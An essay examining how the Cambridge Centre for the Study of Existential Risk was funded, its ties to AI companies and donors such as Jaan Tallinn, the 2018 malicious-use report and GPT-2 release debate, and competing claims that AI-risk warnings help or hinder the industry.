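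In the same month, CSER listed Allan Dafoe as a research affiliate. GovAI, the AI governance group he founded, describes him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind. His job is in the area that CSER's AI researchers study. Affiliates aren't employees, and many of CSER's are former staff or academics elsewhere, so the tie may involve little more than an occasional conversation. But CSER's list gave only names, leaving readers to look up affiliates' employers.

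The clearest recent move by one of CSER's AI researchers was into government. Shahar Avin, who had co-led the 2018 report, joined the UK's AI Safety Institute on secondment in 2024 to lead a grant programme on protecting society from AI risks such as deepfakes and cyberattacks. While at CSER, he had also worked with start-ups in Britain and Israel, according to the University of Cambridge's page *Shahar Avin*. His colleague Haydn Belfield advised governments and "leading technology companies", according to his CSER profile, which doesn't name the companies or state whether they paid.

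In 2026 Google DeepMind hired Henry Shevlin, an associate director of the Leverhulme Centre. Varsity's *Google DeepMind hires Cambridge academic for new ‘Philosopher’ role* reports that he would work on machine consciousness, people's relationships with AI and preparing for artificial general intelligence. CSER never employed him, so his move doesn't count as one of its staff leaving for industry. But researchers on the two centres' joint AI programme can see that a company job is a realistic next step.

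### The report with OpenAI

The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, chaired by Avin and Miles Brundage, who was then at FHI. Of the 36 listed participants, seven worked at OpenAI, DeepMind, Google or Microsoft. Tallinn also attended and was listed under CSER. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to all the participants, so the company employees could comment before publication.

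The report had 26 authors. Four were at CSER (Avin, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Belfield and Simon Beard) and three at OpenAI (Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei). Most of the rest were academics or worked at think tanks and other non-profits, and two were from Endgame, a cybersecurity company. The authors are listed in order of contribution, with Clark third and Amodei last.

Brundage and colleagues looked about five years ahead and asked how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to cause harm. They expected some attacks to take much less work with AI. A fraudster has to research a victim before writing a convincing email, but a program might do both for thousands of people. Drones and hacked cars could cause physical harm, and faked videos and automated propaganda could damage politics.

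They made four general recommendations:

- policymakers should work closely with technical researchers
- AI researchers should consider misuse when they choose what to work on, and warn people who might be affected
- the field should borrow good practice from areas such as computer security
- more kinds of people should join the discussion

These are mild, and none would force a company to do anything. AI researchers normally published their methods and often their code, which also helped anyone who wanted to misuse them. More controversially, Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should sometimes delay publication or withhold results. They suggested studying risk assessments before publication, sharing some results only with trusted groups, and "central access", in which customers use a system without seeing how it works.

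Central access could suit a company very well, because it keeps competitors from copying its models. OpenAI and its main rivals now sell their best models this way. But the authors wrote that nobody should use fears about misuse as an excuse for secrecy "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness", and that anyone restricting publication should explain why in public. They also warned that if people relied on the technology giants for protection, those companies would gain still more data and power.

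The report's scope was more favourable to AI companies. Brundage and colleagues focused on deliberate attacks and left out accidents and a "race to the bottom" on safety between competing developers. The companies themselves create the risk of such a race, and OpenAI was already competing with DeepMind. The authors called the omitted risks real and urgent, and the workshop was about "bad actors" from the start, so they may simply have wanted a manageable subject. Still, deliberate attacks were an easier subject to agree on with people from OpenAI.

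### Did CSER persuade OpenAI to delay GPT-2?

On 14 February 2019, a year after the report, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs. It released only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk.

In its case study for the 2021 assessment of university research, Cambridge gave CSER's "research and lobbying activity" some of the credit for measures that governments and AI businesses had taken to reduce existential risk. Its main example of a business is OpenAI, which Cambridge says delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation".

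"Recommendation" is a little strong, because the report mostly raised delay as a question for research. But Brundage and colleagues also wrote that people should start experimenting with new approaches to openness "where appropriate", and OpenAI described its decision as an experiment. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a post by the AI teaching group fast.ai, quoted the report's recommendations while making a case for releasing the model. So people were already connecting the report with OpenAI's decision in 2019, two years before Cambridge had a reason to.

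As supporting evidence, Cambridge cites a testimonial from the company-backed Partnership on AI, not from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) refers to the organisation's own charter, in which OpenAI had predicted nearly a year earlier that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. The post doesn't mention CSER. OpenAI thanks 11 people for comments on drafts of the post. None were at CSER, though two of them, Dafoe and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, had co-written the 2018 report.

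The best evidence for Cambridge's claim is that three of the seven people who signed OpenAI's post, Amodei, Clark and Brundage, had also co-written the malicious-use report. Brundage had moved from Oxford to OpenAI between the two publications. Spending a year or more on the report probably had some effect on what they did with GPT-2.

But this also makes it hard to say who influenced whom. Two of the three were already at OpenAI when they worked on the report, so they may have brought the idea of delaying publication with them. OpenAI might well have held back GPT-2 even if CSER had never existed. CSER probably helped to develop and spread an idea that people at OpenAI already found attractive, which is real influence, but less than Cambridge's account implies.

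Researchers quoted by Packt Hub disagreed about the delay. Anima Anandkumar accused OpenAI of hype, of spreading fear and of making it harder for others to reproduce the work, while Eric Jang thought the decision would be worthwhile if it got researchers talking about misuse. The EFF, a digital rights group where another of the report's authors had worked, argued that OpenAI could have handled the release much better, whether or not it was right to withhold the model.

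OpenAI announced its profit-making arm a month after GPT-2, and it is hard to tell whether a company is withholding a valuable model for safety or for profit. Brundage and colleagues had warned about exactly this problem. OpenAI did explain its reasons publicly, and it released a larger version in May and the full model later in 2019, after other organisations had released larger models. If it was mainly trying to keep GPT-2 from competitors, it stopped within a year.

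### Influence or closeness?

CSER's defenders can argue that it needed this access. A few AI laboratories were making the decisions that mattered, and no law required them to assess a model before releasing it. Researchers who wanted to change how those laboratories behaved had to persuade the people inside, and writing a report together is a good way to do that. After the GPT-2 debate, CSER researchers worked with the Partnership on AI on more detailed guidance for companies about what to publish.

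A critic would point out that this circle was small. In 2015, before he was known as an OpenAI researcher, Amodei helped Open Philanthropy review applications in the funding round that paid for the joint Oxford and Cambridge project. He later co-wrote the malicious-use report and OpenAI's post on GPT-2. He now runs Anthropic, in which Tallinn is a major investor. Page and Amanda Askell came to the 2017 workshop from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Page was at OpenAI by the time the report appeared, and Askell helped write OpenAI's May 2019 update on GPT-2.

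None of this was improper, and few people were working on these questions at the time. But it is harder to criticise an organisation when your co-authors work there and your friends keep joining it. This effect is nearly impossible to measure, because there is no record of criticism that people decided not to write.

CSER's later work with people in industry gives some idea of whether the closeness made it timid. In 2020 Avin co-led another large report, Toward Trustworthy AI Development. The "mechanisms for supporting verifiable claims" in its subtitle are ways to check whether what developers say about their systems is true. Belfield and Brundage later worked together on a paper about filling gaps in the trustworthy development of AI. A company with something to hide wouldn't welcome such checks, though one that expected to pass might find them useful for proving it was safer than its rivals.

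Belfield has also co-written work on using control over computing power to achieve policy goals, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Haydn Belfield*. Leading AI companies need enormous amounts of computing power to train their models, so such control could go directly against their interests. A government that could track or limit their chips would have a practical way to slow them down. As with Tallinn's proposals, though, some versions could protect the companies already in the lead.

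These examples make it unlikely that CSER's researchers avoided every subject that AI companies might find uncomfortable, but don't show how far the researchers would go when a company they worked with objected. CSER's two written submissions on the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI would be a better test, because the Commission was considering binding rules. Cambridge claims in its case study that CSER had a "significant influence" on the white paper, but doesn't say whether CSER asked for stricter rules than the companies wanted.

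## Did Tallinn or other donors steer the centre's research?

No public evidence shows that Tallinn or any other donor told CSER's researchers what to study or conclude. But donors can influence research without giving orders, because they choose which subjects to fund, and researchers who hope for more money may keep quiet. The best evidence of this in CSER's field is that some senior scholars tried to stop the critical paper *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) because they feared it would offend funders.

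### Tallinn's formal role

Tallinn, CSER's main donor, probably had his greatest formal influence at the beginning. In his August 2013 update, Ó hÉigeartaigh said he would manage the centre under the guidance of Rees, Price and Tallinn. CSER had no researchers yet, so Tallinn couldn't have interfered with their findings, but he could help decide what sort of centre they would join.

By January 2025 CSER listed Tallinn as one of 15 members of its advisory board, not counting the secretary. The others included Rees, the Cambridge conservation biologist William Sutherland, and the centre's director and deputy director. Advisory boards don't usually hire people or approve papers. A director can ignore their advice, but that is harder when the adviser might fund the next post.

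There is no sign that Tallinn picked CSER's staff either. The closest link is that the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, gave money for a director, and that job went to Connelly, a historian.

Tallinn has had more formal power elsewhere. According to the Charity Commission's *Trustees FUTURE OF HUMANITY FOUNDATION*, he became a trustee of a charity that Bostrom chairs in November 2020. Unlike advisers, trustees control a charity's work and management.

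Another Cambridge centre, the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, kept its donors further from its management. Its core funding came from the David and Claudia Harding Foundation. The centre's *Funding* page states that neither the foundation nor the Hardings were represented on its management board, so they didn't control its projects or daily running. All staff and board members declared potential conflicts of interest. The page gives exact amounts even for small grants, including one of £24,818.78, whereas CSER thanks several of its donors without giving amounts.

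The two centres may be less different than this suggests, because an advisory board, unlike a management board, doesn't run a centre. The Hardings could also have shared their opinions informally. But the Winton Centre had a rule that outsiders could understand. CSER would have found that rule awkward to copy because its first donor was also a founder.

On its page about the project funded by its first big grant, CSER states that the opinions are the authors' own and don't necessarily reflect the views of the funder, the Templeton World Charity Foundation. This standard wording mostly protects the foundation from blame for what researchers write, but it doesn't guarantee that the foundation had no influence. Templeton had already made its most important decision when it chose to fund the proposal.

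### "Really just gateway drugs"

The most awkward evidence comes from Tallinn, who told Popular Science in 2018 that CSER's subjects other than AI, such as climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons, were "really just gateway drugs". He hoped people would come because they were worried about something like climate change and stay because of superintelligent AI. According to the magazine, he saw the other subjects mostly as a way to make the threat from AI look legitimate. When a guest at a Cambridge college dinner tried to talk about the news, Tallinn said, "I am not interested in near-term risks."

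Tallinn's remark about most of his colleagues' work was strange for a founder, but he was describing what he hoped CSER would do for his cause. Templeton, rather than Tallinn, was the centre's main funder at the time.

Counting papers can't settle whether Tallinn got what he wanted. If CSER included other subjects to make AI respectable, he would have wanted it to do plenty of good work on them, so a broad mix of research would also fit his plan. The mix can only show whether AI crowded out everything else and whether people who came to study other risks ended up studying AI.

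### What the researchers worked on

The centre also published research on subjects other than AI. The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Four Month Report* (2020), which covers September 2019 to February 2020, highlights six peer-reviewed publications. One is about AI, specifically how openly researchers should publish work that others could misuse. Another models the decline of the Roman Empire and concludes that Rome under Marcus Aurelius should have shrunk its army and territory and stopped debasing its coins.

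The same report allows some other rough counts, and the menu on CSER's website in January 2025 gives one more.

| What was counted | About AI | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications, 2019–2020 | 1 | 6 |
| Policy reports, 2019–2020 | 1, or 2 with one on personalised targeting | 6 |
| New staff, 2019–2020 | 1 | 4 |
| Weekly research seminars, 2019–2020 | 2 | 14 |
| Outside organisations highlighted, 2019–2020 | 3 | 6 |
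| Research programmes, January 2025 | 1 | 7 |

AI seems to have made up between a seventh and a third of CSER's research, though the numbers are small and most come from about half a year. It made up a larger share of the centre's outside contacts, which included Google, DeepMind and the Partnership on AI, as well as the Singapore government, a British military think tank and the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion.

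The first Templeton project had even less on AI than its proposal suggested. AI was one of the proposal's two main examples, but none of the 20 peer-reviewed items CSER lists for the project has a title that is mainly about AI. (One is a special issue on existential risk, which may well include some papers on AI.) The list includes papers on ecosystem collapse, supervolcanoes, chemical weapons, and the neglect of languages other than English in science. It doesn't include CSER's report with OpenAI staff.

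CSER's best-known work in 2022 was also on risks other than AI. In its grant summary, the Future of Life Institute picked out two of the centre's 24 publications that year: "Climate Endgame", on catastrophic climate change, and an article on why governments should prepare for huge volcanic eruptions.

People who came to study other risks didn't necessarily move on to AI. Lara Mani, who joined in January 2020 with a doctorate on using video games to teach people in the Caribbean about volcanoes, doesn't seem to have done so. In 2024 CSER announced that she had won an award from the Geological Society, and she was still at the centre in January 2025.

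These counts probably understate the AI work, because CSER shares its AI programme with the Leverhulme Centre. By January 2025 CSER listed Ó hÉigeartaigh, who leads the programme, among its alumni, along with the AI researchers Jess Whittlestone and John Burden. AI is also prominent in CSER's account of its achievements, where the only examples under "Establishing a field" are from AI: the 2015 conference in Puerto Rico that CSER helped to organise, and the Leverhulme Centre. AI, Tallinn's favourite subject, may therefore have mattered more to the centre than its share of the papers suggests.

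Other advisers had favourite subjects too. In an interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation, Ó hÉigeartaigh said that Dasgupta and Sutherland had guided CSER on species loss and that Rees had advised it on bioweapons. He named Tallinn, Price and the computer scientist Stuart Russell as the advisers who had raised concerns about controlling AI. Asked what kept him awake, he named nuclear war first, then climate change and biodiversity, and AI only later. Templeton had paid for work on all of these subjects, so he had a reason to sound broad-minded, but CSER's publications support his account.

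Rees's interests haven't changed much. Physics Today (2026) reports that his worst nightmare is an engineered pandemic or the breakdown of global electricity and internet networks. He also directed the second Templeton project. If founders steered the centre towards their own fears, Rees probably did so at least as much as Tallinn.

None of this shows whether the researchers who did study AI were gentler with the companies Tallinn had invested in. Finding out would require comparing what they wrote about those companies with what similar researchers he didn't fund wrote about them.

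### Influence without instructions

Donors usually influence research by choosing what to fund. Tallinn's 2021 gift to CSER was for general support, so the centre could have spent it on other subjects, such as volcanic risks. His next known gift, in 2024, went to the joint AI programme. This gave researchers already studying AI money for staff, while their colleagues had to look for funding elsewhere, so Tallinn didn't need to ask anyone to study AI.

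Open Philanthropy has done this on a much larger scale. Cremer and Kemp added up its grants in December 2021 and found $196 million for risks from AI, almost twice the $99 million for biosecurity and preparing for pandemics. Some of the AI money was for risks well short of extinction. In 2024 CSER announced that its researcher Alexandru Marcoci had won funding from an Open Philanthropy programme to test how well AI agents do real-world tasks. He may have wanted to study that anyway, but the funder had chosen the topic before he applied.

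Funders can also affect what researchers choose not to write. According to CSER's *Support us*, none of its work would be possible without donors, so its staff have a reason not to annoy them. A researcher might drop a critical paper without being asked to, and the donor would never know about it.

Hiring can have a similar effect if a centre recruits people who already agree with its donors. CSER had close ties to effective altruism, the movement that supplied some of its early money. In October 2019 three of its researchers and a recent visitor spoke at the movement's London conference. The day after the conference ended, Haydn Belfield gave his CSER colleagues an introduction to effective altruism, which suggests that some of them did not know it well. The following week's seminar was about the centre's approach to politics and power, and included a briefing from a local climate campaigner.

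CSER's recruitment was also fairly open, and not everyone in its network shared Tallinn's background. The four new staff in the 2020 report included a molecular biologist who had worked on security policy, an engineer from the energy and water sectors, and Mani. CSER was also recruiting up to four researchers from "any relevant field of expertise".

### What "Democratising Risk" argued

Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp was at CSER when they published the paper in December 2021. Tallinn had given money to both institutions.

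Cremer and Kemp argue that the study of existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three views. Two of them, which they call total utilitarianism (creating as much well-being as possible) and transhumanism (outgrowing human biology), are behind Bostrom's definition. The third is strong longtermism, the view that effects on the distant future should sometimes decide what we do now.

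Most people probably don't hold all three, which together lead to some odd conclusions. For example, under Bostrom's original definition, as Cremer and Kemp read it, it would be an existential catastrophe if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years but never made much technological progress.

Cremer and Kemp think these beliefs also affect which dangers get attention. In their view, researchers who look for a single hazard that could kill everyone will favour speculative ones like AI, because they can describe a complete scenario that nobody can yet rule out. Climate change is backed by far more data but is harder to describe as the direct cause of extinction. Cremer and Kemp would rather ask how much each danger adds to the overall risk, including by making other disasters worse.

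Cremer and Kemp argue that the field relies heavily on billionaires and millionaires, who "often" hold advisory positions too. A footnote gives examples, including Musk, Open Philanthropy's founders, and Tallinn, whom it identifies as a co-founder of CSER. Cremer and Kemp also think the techno-utopian approach resembles a popular Silicon Valley ideology and appeals to important funders. They want the field to recruit people with more varied backgrounds and values, avoid conflicts of interest, and put its policy proposals to assemblies of ordinary citizens.

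This is a good reason to worry about a small group of donors, but it doesn't show that donors changed anyone's findings. Bostrom published his definition in 2002, five years before Tallinn discovered Yudkowsky's essays. Rich people who liked the ideas later helped spread them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a similar selection in technology research, where funders support people who already agree with them.

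CSER isn't a very good example of the problem either. Cremer and Kemp mention only a few attempts at a different approach. One, a 2018 paper called "Governing Boring Apocalypses", is on CSER's list for the Templeton project, and Shahar Avin of CSER led another. Cremer and Kemp complain that hardly anyone uses these alternatives. By May 2021, other scholars had cited "Governing Boring Apocalypses" 24 times and Bostrom's two main papers 1,046 times, although his had been out for much longer.

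CSER researchers had criticised the field before. In a paper in the 2020 report, they reviewed how people estimate the probability of human extinction and found that the field often relied on badly made estimates when better methods existed. That criticism was about methods, whereas Cremer and Kemp went on to question who was funding the field.

They also criticised the technology industry, naming "enormous technology firms" among the main creators of catastrophic hazards, along with powerful states and military-industrial complexes. They objected that scholars rarely asked how to stop dangerous technologies. Tallinn came to agree with them on that last point. He signed the call for a pause in AI training 15 months later.

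### The warnings and the replies

In a blog post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021; "EA" is effective altruism), Cremer described how people had reacted to drafts of the paper. The published version was the 28th. More than 20 people had reviewed the paper, and Cremer and Kemp had chosen about half of the reviewers because those people were likely to disagree. Some reviewers were helpful. Others accused the pair of bad intentions or tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders. Senior scholars told Cremer and Kemp privately that criticising the movement's central figures would make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

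Cremer admitted that she and her co-author didn't know whether these fears were justified. She said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper, and had considered publishing it anonymously. Others thanked them privately but didn't want to be associated with the arguments. She called for breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers, and making each organisation less dependent on technology billionaires.

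Cremer gives one side of a dispute, and she doesn't name the people who gave the warnings or say whether any worked at CSER. She doesn't accuse Tallinn of anything. But her main claim doesn't depend on whether any funder would have withdrawn money over criticism. If senior scholars believed that criticism would lead to a loss of funding and told younger colleagues so, the funders were already influencing research, perhaps without knowing it.

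Several funders replied in the comments. Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry about what had happened and offered to help pay for serious criticism of the movement's ideas. The head of EA Funds also expressed interest in funding critiques. Another commenter wrote that whoever had given the warnings "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and that publishing the paper had been right.

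These replies are encouraging, and there is no known case of a funder punishing Cremer or Kemp. But it is easy to welcome criticism when people are watching, and an applicant rejected a year later can't tell whether the proposal was weak or the funder held a grudge. One anonymous commenter still thought that open disagreement would probably ruin any chance of a job or grant from the movement's organisations.

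Other readers thought the paper deserved a rough reception. A commenter called Rubi found it poorly argued because it covered too much and skipped obvious counterarguments, such as how a democratic process would represent people who haven't been born yet. Cremer replied that an overview of a whole field had to be broad, and that nobody expected the field's leading texts to answer every objection.

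She also mentioned Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's former executive director, who had read a draft and called it polemical several times. He had advised them both to concentrate on one section and to compare the techno-utopian approach with its alternatives. Cremer thought these requests contradicted each other. Ó hÉigeartaigh answered that he was on leave and hadn't read the final version, which he imagined was much better. His criticism sounds like ordinary academic disagreement, and Cremer doesn't say that he tried to stop the paper. Still, a junior researcher may find it hard to separate a senior colleague's opinion of a paper from the effect that opinion could have on their next contract.

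The commenters also argued about whether funders should support work they disagree with. One pointed out that nobody expects an animal rights charity to fund people who don't care about animals. Another answered that funders struggle to tell bad research from research they dislike, so paying only for good work can easily turn into paying for agreement. Both are right, and the danger of funding only agreement depends mostly on how many funders there are. A researcher rejected by one foundation can try another, unless the foundations all share the same opinions and advisers. CSER was better protected than many organisations in its field, because Templeton and the Isaac Newton Trust had no obvious reason to care what Kemp thought of effective altruism.

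### What happened to Kemp

Kemp kept working with CSER after the paper came out, and was lead author on "Climate Endgame", which appeared in August 2022. The Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn co-founded, used "Climate Endgame" as one of two examples of the work its money was supporting, even though Kemp had criticised the field's reliance on rich donors. By January 2025 Kemp had left the staff, but CSER still listed him as a research affiliate.

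Tallinn's known gifts for CSER's general work stopped after 2021, the year of the paper, but no evidence links the two, and CSER may not have applied again. The Future of Life Institute's much larger grant also makes it unlikely that the people who decided on it held a grudge.

In September 2024 two CSER researchers, SJ Beard and Tom Hobson, included a new version of the paper near the front of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, to which Ó hÉigeartaigh also contributed. The opening summary of this version, Cremer and Kemp (2024), describes the techno-utopian approach as aligned with the interests of "elites who are also contributing to existential risk". The chapter's examples of who creates the hazards include big technology companies, and by then Tallinn had owned part of Anthropic for three years.

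## Does the funding support the claim that AI-risk warnings serve the industry?

Tallinn's seed gift to CSER does little to support the claim that warnings about AI serve the AI industry. In 2012 the industry had almost nothing to advertise. DeepMind, in which Tallinn had very probably invested by then, was a small start-up. The claim is more plausible today, because AI companies sell powerful models and some of their shareholders pay for research into how dangerous AI is.

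### How a warning could help an AI company

Warnings of extinction may advertise AI's power, lead to rules that protect big companies, and draw attention away from harm that AI does now, such as biased decisions, for which companies might have to pay. A chief executive who sincerely fears extinction may still gain from saying so, and is probably more convincing than one who doesn't.

Ball makes the most sweeping version of the claim in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, calling extinction by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI companies of using unproven warnings to justify regulations that restrict smaller rivals. But some critics of the industry think the danger is real. d’Ancona (2026), in *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, complains that Anthropic talks piously about averting an apocalypse while its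 stock-market listing and the pace of the technology bring one closer.

In Britain, critics made the charge when the government held its AI Safety Summit in 2023. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) accused the big technology companies of shifting attention from their present misdeeds and "pulling up the drawbridge" against newcomers. Its evidence is mostly personal and financial ties. For example, Matt Clifford, one of the prime minister's representatives for the summit, had co-founded a company in which two of DeepMind's founders had invested. Such ties are worth knowing about, but they don't show that anybody changed a policy to help DeepMind.

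The article doesn't mention Tallinn or CSER, but it reports that David Krueger, an adviser to the government's taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from effective altruist bodies. In 2021 Tallinn gave $1 million to the Cambridge engineering group that Krueger ran, so the $2.3 million may include some of Tallinn's money.

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of technology companies, makes a more careful argument. It says that worries about extinction often overshadowed AI's material harms in policy debates, and cites a 2023 Politico article about "Silicon Valley doomers" and Rishi Sunak's AI plans. It also argues that philanthropists' interest in extinction helped bring governments closer to the industry, because the resulting safety work was mostly voluntary and company-led.

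CSER is a poor example of AI-risk warnings distracting from more immediate harms. Less than half of its research is about AI, and its best-known AI report covered fraud, hacking and propaganda in the near future.

The British online magazine Spiked (2023) argues that these ideas would have stayed obscure if billionaires' money hadn't made them respectable. That is only partly true of CSER, whose respectability came mainly from Cambridge and from people like Rees.

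### Critics who name Tallinn

Most of these critics pay more attention to Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Open Philanthropy, or to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster, than to Tallinn. Cremer and Kemp, who named Tallinn as both a donor and a co-founder of CSER, came closer than most to criticising the centre's funding.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres also name Tallinn. They coined the term TESCREAL for a group of overlapping movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru's institute, DAIR, presents their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* as an explanation of why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they list Tallinn among the influential people who share these ideologies or their vision of the future,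 along with Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the investor Marc Andreessen.

Gebru and Torres may well be right that hopes and fears about superhuman AI have common origins. But Andreessen opposes attempts to slow AI down and Tallinn wants a moratorium, so belonging to the group they call TESCREAL is weak evidence of whether someone's warnings help the industry. Torres doesn't treat everyone in existential-risk research as an enemy, and co-wrote a history of the field with Beard of CSER. Torres also needs donors, and in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (2026) describes founding an anti-TESCREAL institute and asks readers to help fund it.

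The most specific complaint about Tallinn's money concerns SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies on safety. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack post, names Tallinn as SaferAI's main funder and objects that he is also an early investor in Anthropic and that an Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI. The post also calls him an observer on Anthropic's board, which would be a closer tie than shares alone, but it isn't a strong source. It admits that SaferAI's three downgrades suggest its ratings aren't simply friendly, but argues that the arrangement is wrong whatever the ratings are.

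That objection is reasonable for an organisation that grades companies, because a better grade could help a shareholder directly. It doesn't apply to the seed gift, which paid for lectures, workshops and grant applications. It applies a little more to Tallinn's 2024 gift, since CSER's AI researchers write about how companies should behave.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Other critics accuse the same donors of trying to hold the industry back. In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology culture. She had traced more than $1 billion for work on existential risk from AI to a few donors, including Tallinn. Open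 Philanthropy was by far the largest.

Weiss-Blatt describes hundreds of groups as a "top down" movement rather than a grassroots one. Sacks went further and argued that the money had changed public opinion. He cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. This is weak evidence, because the two countries differ in many other ways, including what their media can say. To show that the donors were responsible, Sacks would need evidence that American opinion worsened after the spending and that people had come to fear the things the donors warn about.

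Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not extinction. If he is right, the donors have neither distracted the public much from immediate harms nor created most of its fears, which weakens the arguments of both sets of critics.

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt published a new map with a total of about $2.9 billion. This includes projected as well as past funding, so the increase from $1 billion doesn't mean that donors gave another $1.9 billion in under a year. Some of Tallinn's money reached the Survival and Flourishing Fund through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, so carelessly adding up the grants could count that money more than once.

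Tallinn's known gifts to CSER, roughly $700,000, make up at most about one dollar in every 4,000 of the map's total. The map includes the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which didn't exist when Tallinn made the seed gift. By comparison, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million in 2019 to launch a single centre for security and emerging technology, according to *Timeline of AI safety*.

Other reported totals are much larger. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a blog post, quotes a New York Post article about a report by the Bull Moose Project. According to the Post, a network around Moskovitz's organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, had spent $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion. The blogger calls the Post's article deceptive. The article puts donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, only about a tenth of the $5.9 billion.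 Much of the rest probably went to causes unrelated to AI, such as global health, which Moskovitz's organisation also funds.

### Can both charges be true?

The two charges describe the same donors but require their money to have nearly opposite effects.

| | The warnings help the industry | The warnings are a campaign against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public opinion | People think AI is powerful and want to use it or invest in it | People distrust AI and want less of it |
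| Regulation | Rules are weak, or mainly hurt small rivals | Strict rules slow the leading companies |
| What a donor who owns AI shares gets | More valuable shares | Slower AI, but probably less valuable shares |
| Evidence against the charge | Big companies fight the rules | The donors also pay for work at AI companies |

The response to California's SB 1047 is evidence against both. The bill would have required the largest AI companies to document and review a narrow class of very advanced models. Small companies would have had little to fear from it, yet AI Now reports that large parts of the industry fought it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Congress that regulation was "essential", but fifteen months later the company lobbied against part of the bill. The governor vetoed it. Companies may benefit from talking about danger and regulation in general, but they don't seem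 to think that every safety rule would protect them.

The funding also fits poorly with the other charge, that the donors are campaigning against the industry. According to Byline Times, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Roytburg notes that it has funded safety research at OpenAI and Anthropic. These grants make more sense if the donors expected someone to build advanced AI and wanted to make it safer, which is roughly why Tallinn says he invests in AI companies.

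Some critics combine the two charges. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump accuse "doomers" of holding America back and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, which received early investment from both Moskovitz and Tallinn. The charges are compatible, because a rule can hurt the industry as a whole and still help one company if it hurts that company's rivals more. But Anthropic first opposed SB 1047 and then gave it only hedged support, which would be surprising if the company expected the bill to give it a big advantage.

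The accusers have financial interests as well. Gizmodo's *438 Reasons to Doubt That David Sacks Should Work* reports that Sacks or his venture firm had 438 investments in software and hardware companies that pitched themselves as AI companies. If Tallinn's shares are a reason to be careful about his warnings, the same caution applies to Sacks's reassurances. Neither man's investments can show how dangerous AI is. Adelstein similarly said that rich people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it".

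### What was there to sell in 2012?

When Cambridge announced CSER in November 2012, DeepMind was two years old and had no product that the public could buy. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. So the seed gift can't have been part of a campaign to sell chatbots or to protect today's leading companies from competition.

Bostrom had published his definition of existential risk ten years before the Cambridge centre was founded, and his Oxford institute started with a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, a writer on computing, gave the university in 2005. Rich technologists were paying for this kind of research before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic could have gained anything from it.

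The argument about regulation also fits 2012 poorly. When Tallinn called for policy to prevent AI accidents that February, strict rules would probably have been harder on small companies like DeepMind than on Google, which could have afforded the lawyers needed to comply.

But the dates don't rule out a role for Tallinn's interest as an early investor in DeepMind. A start-up without a product depends on other people believing that its technology will work, and CSER's launch showed newspaper readers that serious people at Cambridge expected machines to surpass humans. That could have made it slightly easier for DeepMind to hire researchers or find investors. Google bought the company 14 months later. Tallinn presumably made money from the sale, which according to the London Review of Books made one of the founders, Mustafa Suleyman, "fabulously wealthy" at thirty.

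There is no evidence that CSER affected the sale of DeepMind. CSER's introduction also did not mention the company, which counts against the idea that Tallinn was using the centre to promote it.

The dates also don't rule out that companies used the ideas later. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that activists who wanted to slow AI development have only accelerated it. Anthropic is a good example, because its founders promised to be more careful than their rivals and then joined the race. Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* observes that rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists are common among both the people building AI and those warning about it.

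CSER may have contributed to this by making concern about AI risk respectable. A young researcher who learned from such a centre that AI could end the world might well have gone to work for a company that promised to build it safely. In that case the warnings did serve the industry, whatever Tallinn intended. But this would be a side effect of persuading people, and it could have happened just as easily if the donor had owned no AI shares.

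### Safety money from AI shares

A growing share of the money for AI safety may come from the companies that researchers are warning about. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed its shares.

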